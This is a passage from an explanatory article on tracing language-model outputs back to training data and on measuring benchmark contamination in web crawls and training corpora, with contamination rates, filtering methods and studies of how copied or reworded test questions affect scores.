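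In a Tolkien-style story, OLMo wrote "I'm going on an adventure", which also appears in a piece of hobbit fan fiction. The match proves that the phrase was not new, but not that OLMo took it from the fan fiction, since many other documents could contain the same five common words. The match is also weak evidence about whether the plot or the surrounding sentences are original.

The third response correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. One of its steps calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10:

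10! / (4! × (10 − 4)!) = 210

The same line, down to the formatting, is in the post-training data. An index of the pre-training data alone might have missed it. The model had seen this step worked out, but that doesn't mean it had seen the competition problem or that it couldn't do the calculation without the example. To test whether it needed the example, researchers would have to compare its accuracy on calculations in the training data with its accuracy on similar ones that are not.

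### A match is not a cause

The main objection to OLMoTrace is that a matching document may not have influenced the response. Liu and colleagues accept this and warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the response or as evidence that it is true. But they also justify the method by assuming that documents with overlapping text are likely to be influential, which they don't test.

A match found by OLMoTrace is weakest as evidence of a source when the phrase is short and common, because a model may produce such a phrase simply because it is predictable. The model may also have learned a fact from text that worded it differently, which OLMoTrace won't find.

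Researchers can test whether matching text caused a model's output by removing that text and training the model again. In the *Train Once, Answer All* experiment, the retrained model could still complete most of the removed sequences, so it had not needed the exact copies. Ken Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) likewise conclude in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that n-gram overlap is an inadequate test of whether a text was in the training data, because a model can learn the text from other information.

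### Estimating influence

Matlin and colleagues tried to estimate influence directly, using gradients to study which kinds of text support which abilities in OLMo 3 7B. A gradient is the direction in which a piece of text would push the model's weights during training. If a document and a test question push the weights in similar directions, training on the document probably helped the model with the question, and if they push in opposite directions, it probably hurt. Unlike OLMoTrace, this method can connect a document to an answer that shares none of its words.

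The scores for single documents are too noisy to rely on, so Matlin and colleagues sorted the documents into 576 categories, combining 24 topics with 24 formats. For each category and benchmark, they calculated:

influence = average of s(d, q) over all sampled documents d in the category and all questions q in the benchmark

Here s(d, q) measures how well the two gradients agree. Because the result is an average per document, a rare category can score higher than a common one that contributed more to the model overall.

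Calculating gradients takes a lot of computing, so Matlin and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 documents per category, whereas OLMoTrace searches all the training data. Their sample totaled 5.68 million documents, about 0.45% of the 1.26 billion distinct documents in Dolma 3's pre-training mix. The categories also leave out code, Wikipedia and some mathematical and scientific text. The project still took about 37,000 hours of computing on top-end graphics processors.

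SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations, stood out because literature, social life and customer support helped with it, while technical documentation helped most with the other three benchmarks. Its highest-scoring category was literature in the format of customer support, an odd combination whose documents are short and full of "I" and "you".

Influence scores are still estimates, so Matlin and colleagues tested them by unlearning. They trained the model further to make it forget the documents with the highest scores, then measured how much accuracy it lost. For comparison, they did the same with random documents on the same topics. The project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the median difference between the two losses:

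| Benchmark | What it tests | Extra loss of accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | Social reasoning | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | Scientific and technical knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | Social science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | Science reasoning | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The test clearly supports the scores for only one of the four benchmarks. For ARC-Challenge, unlearning the supposedly influential documents did slightly less damage than unlearning random ones. Ai2's August 2026 article *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* mentions only the SocialIQA result. Unlearning a document also isn't the same as never having trained on it, since the extra training can affect the model in other ways.

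Matlin and colleagues make no claims about individual documents. A user can't learn from their method or from OLMoTrace which document led OLMo to write a particular sentence.

### Other wordings and private text

Exact search also has trouble measuring how often a subject appears in the training data. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) describes an attempt to use infini-gram to count mentions of 6,048 academic papers in OLMo 2's data. The first queries combined each paper's capitalized title with the name of its first author. A different query format gave far lower average counts, for little-cited and highly cited papers alike. The study concludes that such counts do not reliably measure how common a paper is.

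In November 2026, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers presented InfiniSearch, which searches for related terms as well as the ones the user typed, a technique called keyword expansion. It can find documents that make the same point in other words, but a shared topic is weaker evidence of a connection than a long verbatim match.

Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace could expose copyrighted text, personal information and toxic content in the training data. Dolma was already public, but few people would download trillions of tokens to look for one person's address, whereas a search engine can find it in milliseconds. People can also use the search to check whether their own details are there. Matlin and colleagues avoided adding to the risk by paraphrasing their examples and withholding the scores of individual documents.

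## How many benchmark questions are already in web text?

OLMoTrace searches training text for matches to a model's answer. Researchers can also search it for test questions. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Benchmark contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers are in the text used to train the models it tests. A model may then recall the answers instead of working them out, in which case its score overstates how well it would do on new questions.

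Most developers keep their training text private, but much of it comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that holds about a petabyte (1,000 terabytes) of text. Anyone who can search the archive can see which benchmark questions a developer's training text might contain. Infini-gram's index is too large for an archive of this size. The Allen School, the University of Washington's computer science school, estimates that storing an index of the whole Internet with earlier methods would cost about $500,000 a month.

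In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a search engine with a much smaller index than Infini-gram's. They used it to check 24 benchmarks for questions that already appear in web text.

### A compressed index

Infini-gram mini uses an FM-index, which Paolo Ferragina and Giovanni Manzini described in 2000 and which biologists use to search DNA. A suffix array needs the full text beside it. An FM-index replaces the text with a rearranged copy, which lists the character just before each suffix, in the sorted order of the suffixes. For the earlier toy string "aabaca", with "$" marking the end, it looks like this:

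| Rank | Starting position | Suffix | Character before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | $ | a |
| 1 | 5 | a$ | c |
| 2 | 0 | aabaca$ | $ |
| 3 | 1 | abaca$ | a |
| 4 | 3 | aca$ | b |
| 5 | 2 | baca$ | a |
| 6 | 4 | ca$ | a |

The engine reads a query backwards. To count "ba", it starts with the "a". The suffixes that start with "a" are at ranks 1 to 4, and the characters before them are c, $, a and b. Only one of these is "b", so "ba" occurs once.

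The index can also leave out most of the starting positions. Suppose it keeps only those at ranks 0, 3 and 6. The match for "ba" is at rank 5, so its position is missing. The character before it is the third "a" in the last column. Sorting keeps equal letters in the same order, so this "a" begins the third suffix that starts with "a", at rank 3. The index stores position 1 for rank 3, so the match is one character later, at position 2.

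Infini-gram mini keeps every 32nd position and every 64th entry of the reverse list, which maps positions to ranks and is needed to rebuild passages of text. The rearranged text compresses to about a quarter of its original size, and the stored positions bring the whole index to 0.44 times the size of the original text.

Infini-gram's index of the Pile should be about four and a half times the size of infini-gram mini's. At 7 bytes for each of the Pile's 380 billion tokens, it should take up about 2.7 terabytes, compared with 0.59 for infini-gram mini. Liu puts the saving at a factor of twelve, but this assumes that infini-gram needs six bytes for every byte of text. It needs less because it indexes tokens rather than characters.

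The team indexed 83 terabytes of text in 99 days of computing on one machine. The text includes the Pile, seven unfiltered Common Crawl snapshots from January to July 2025, and DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte training corpus filtered from about a decade of crawls. Indexing all of Common Crawl would take about 1,200 days on one machine, or less than a day on 1,500 machines.

The smaller index makes queries slower, because the engine has to read from scattered places on the disk for each character of the query. Counting a 100-character string in the Pile takes 0.7 seconds, compared with 13 milliseconds for infini-gram. Counting a 1,000-character string takes 8 seconds in the January crawl and 25 seconds in DCLM-baseline. AND queries are impractical, since the engine would have to find the position of every match.

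### Clean, suspicious and dirty

Xu and colleagues tested up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark. For each question, their program takes every 50-character substring that starts at the beginning of a word, and calculates:

η = substrings that occur in the corpus / all substrings

A question is clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between. If a question has 40 substrings and the corpus contains 34 of them, η is 85% and the question is dirty.

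Small edits can change the result. Fifty characters of English cover eight or nine words, so changing one word in the middle of a question stops about nine substrings from matching. If a web page copies the 40-substring question with one word changed, η falls to 31/40, or 78%, and the question is classed only as suspicious. Changing a capital letter to lowercase has the same effect.

For reading tests such as SQuAD, the program checks the passage instead of the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, which most developers deliberately include in their training data. A dirty SQuAD entry therefore shows only that the corpus contains the Wikipedia paragraph, and the questions about it may not be there.

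### Rates by benchmark and crawl

The table gives the percentage of dirty questions for nine of the 24 benchmarks. The months are those of the 2025 crawls.

| Benchmark | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Pile | DCLM-baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 13.5 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 | 13.2 | 28.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 11.9 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 34.1 |
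| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 14.6 | 30.2 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 13.2 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 15.6 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 2.7 | 33.0 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 | 2.8 | 40.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.0 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| MGSM (questions from GSM8K) | 5.6 | 1.6 | 35.6 | 0.8 | 72.8 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 10.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
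| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from the team's public bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, where anyone can submit a benchmark for checking. The team promised regular updates for new crawls, but the page doesn't date its latest update. In October 2026, its newest results were for the June 2025 crawl. Liu's thesis has almost the same figures. One of its tables gives 5.0% for GSM8K in DCLM-baseline, but its detailed counts show 4 questions in 1,000, which agrees with the bulletin.

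Some contamination rates are zero only because the benchmark is newer than the corpus. The Pile dates from 2020 and DCLM-baseline's text from 2022 or earlier, so neither could contain questions from a 2024 competition. Among the contaminated benchmarks, MMLU's rate varies least across corpora, probably because many websites host the same exam questions.

The GSM8K rate was below 1% in April, 74.2% in May and 7.3% in June. Liu doesn't explain the jump, but a few pages are probably enough to cause it, because each crawl collects different pages and one page can hold hundreds of questions. In May, another 21% of the questions were suspicious, so about 95% had at least a partial match. This would fit a copy of the whole test with small changes in formatting.

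The March figures seem to come from a partial copy of GSM8K's test set. MGSM uses 250 of the 1,319 questions in that set. In March, 89 of those 250 were dirty, as were 69 of the 1,000 questions sampled from GSM8K. A sample of 1,000 should include about 67 of the 89, so nearly all the dirty questions seem to be among MGSM's 250.

A benchmark with few dirty questions can still have many partial matches. LiveCodeBench never had a dirty question, but 274 of its 880 questions were suspicious in the April crawl. In the June crawl, 77 of the 164 questions in HumanEval, another programming test, were suspicious. Programming problems share stock phrases and lines of code, so many of these matches may be harmless, but others could be lightly edited copies.

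The rates also depend on how much text researchers search. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) looked for 13-word sequences that benchmark questions share with samples of up to a million documents from each of four open corpora. For nine of twelve benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of the questions matched. The rates for a whole corpus could be much higher, since a question that appears on a handful of pages will rarely turn up in a small sample.

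### Did the answers appear too?

A copied question is more useful to a model if the answer is next to it. Liu and the team had GPT-4o-mini sort the dirty questions from three corpora, using about 850 characters of text around each question's rarest matching substring:

| What the excerpt contained | Pile | DCLM-baseline | January crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and exact answer | 72.5% | 82.6% | 58% |
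| Question, with the answer in other words | 4.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Question without the correct answer | 18.1% | 10.9% | 30.2% |
| False positive | 3.1% | 1% | 3% |

The false positives were very short questions. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?", from a test of common sense, also appears in an unrelated dialogue. Some questions listed without an answer may have one further down the page, beyond the excerpt.

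Nobody has published these shares for the May crawl, so it isn't clear how many of its GSM8K questions came with correct answers. The main source of dirty GSM8K questions in the January crawl was a dataset built to test whether models can spot errors. Its solutions are deliberately wrong, so a model that memorized them could do worse on GSM8K.

### What developers remove

A benchmark question in a web crawl may never reach a model, because developers usually search their training data for test questions and remove what they find. Marin, an open project to train language models, started its latest large run with 25.25 trillion tokens. Its filter removes every document that contains an exact 13-word match with a benchmark, according to *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026). This removed 13.66 billion tokens, or about 0.05%. Held also warns that the part of a dataset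 labelled as training data may contain the test set of an existing benchmark.

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from a university in Abu Dhabi, describes a more selective filter that builds on a tool from Ai2. The filter looks for runs of 8 tokens from a test question, extends each match for as long as the text is identical, and gives more weight to rare sequences. A document that copies both question and answer scores higher than one that copies only the question. The developers removed 88,625 documents, and MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, accounted for 84.6% of the matches.

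They scanned for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 they report results on. Questions from the others are still in the training data, so anyone who later tests the models on one of those benchmarks should first check it for matches.

K2-Horizon's developers say their filter will not find paraphrased or translated questions. By matching runs of 8 tokens, *Apertus* (2025) did find hundreds of translated problems, including mathematics problems whose formulas were the same in English and Urdu. This method would probably have missed a translated question with no formulas. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), a training corpus machine-translated into 36 languages, avoided part of this problem by filtering the English documents before translation.

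NVIDIA's filter for the data in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) looks for similar meaning as well as shared word sequences, then uses a language model to judge the likeliest pairs. In a trial with deliberately altered questions from two benchmarks, the model recognised 87.5% of those from one and 79.1% from the other. The filter removed 20,671 examples from the post-training data. These were only 0.09% of the total, but they matched 1,808 test questions, 6% of those in the 30 benchmarks NVIDIA checked.

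### Do copied questions raise scores?

Xu and colleagues say contamination could lead people to overestimate what models can do. Their contamination rates can't measure how large this effect is, partly because a question counts as dirty whether the corpus contains it once or a thousand times.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies barely changed the scores, but around 100 copies raised them sharply. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized solutions without learning how to solve the problems.

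The largest of these models had 344 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as K2-Horizon's largest model. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, so ten copies could matter more today. But training longer on fresh text weakened the effect, and developers now train on far more text per parameter than Schaeffer and colleagues did in their main experiment. In *Train Once, Answer All*, repeating benchmark questions 144 times early in training still had a significant effect long after the last repetition, but intermediate numbers of repetitions did not.

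For a finished model, researchers can compare its scores on copied and uncopied questions. The developers of *HRM-Text* (2026), a family of small language models, sorted questions into four overlapping groups by how much of each question occurred in the training data. For each group, they calculated:

Z = (average score in the group − expected average) / standard deviation

The expected average and standard deviation are those of a random group of the same size. The developers concluded that contamination had raised the scores only if Z was above 2 or below −2 in all four groups. Their 0.6-billion-parameter model showed no such effect. This demanding standard could miss a moderate effect. The comparison can also mislead if the copied questions are easier or harder than the rest.

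### Reworded questions

Exact searches and filters miss training examples that teach the same solution in different words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues looked for such examples, which they call semantic duplicates, in the open training data for Ai2's Olmo 3. They searched 1% of the pre-training text and all of the post-training data. A program picked out the passages closest in meaning to each test question, and a language model judged a selection of them.

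Every question in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the questions in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems. Spiesberger and colleagues ran published filters on these duplicates. A 50-character match, the length Xu and colleagues use, caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. All the filters together caught 10.9% and 0.6%, respectively.

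The definition of a duplicate is broad, however. One MBPP question is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is a different function that does the same thing. Many programming courses include this exercise, so the 100% figure partly reflects how ordinary MBPP's questions are.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 had reported scores, in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. Ai2 had filtered the data for test questions but missed these, and has since corrected the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because the data was public.

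To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 7B on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose from 66% to 86–88% on both that half and the other half. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles brought little or no gain and in one case lowered accuracy. Training on reworded problems from MBPP, a programming test, raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points. Scores on HumanEval, another programming test, rose too, so the model had probably learned some programming that was useful beyond one test.

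The MuSR result seems to conflict with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that their models gained nothing on reworded problems. But Schaeffer's team trained tiny models from scratch on exact copies, while Spiesberger and colleagues gave a capable model varied examples with worked reasoning late in its training. A model that can already reason may learn a test's format and typical solution from a few hundred examples.

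Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a contamination rate they consider realistic, with four reworded duplicates of each practised question per 10,000 training examples. Olmo 3 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unpractised MuSR questions than the same models did after clean training. However, the rate is an estimate for MBPP, and the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched. They also duplicated 125 questions at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training examples, and the models went through them ten times. Olmo 3 showed no gain on the unpractised questions halfway through training, and part of its final lead came from a drop in the clean model's score.

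Spiesberger and colleagues recommend that developers report a second benchmark from the same field beside each result. If a model improves on only one of the two, it may have learned that test more than the skill being tested. The second benchmark has to be easy enough to show improvement. This was a problem in their own MuSR experiment, where Olmo 3 scored 28% on the detective stories used for comparison and guessing would give about 24%.
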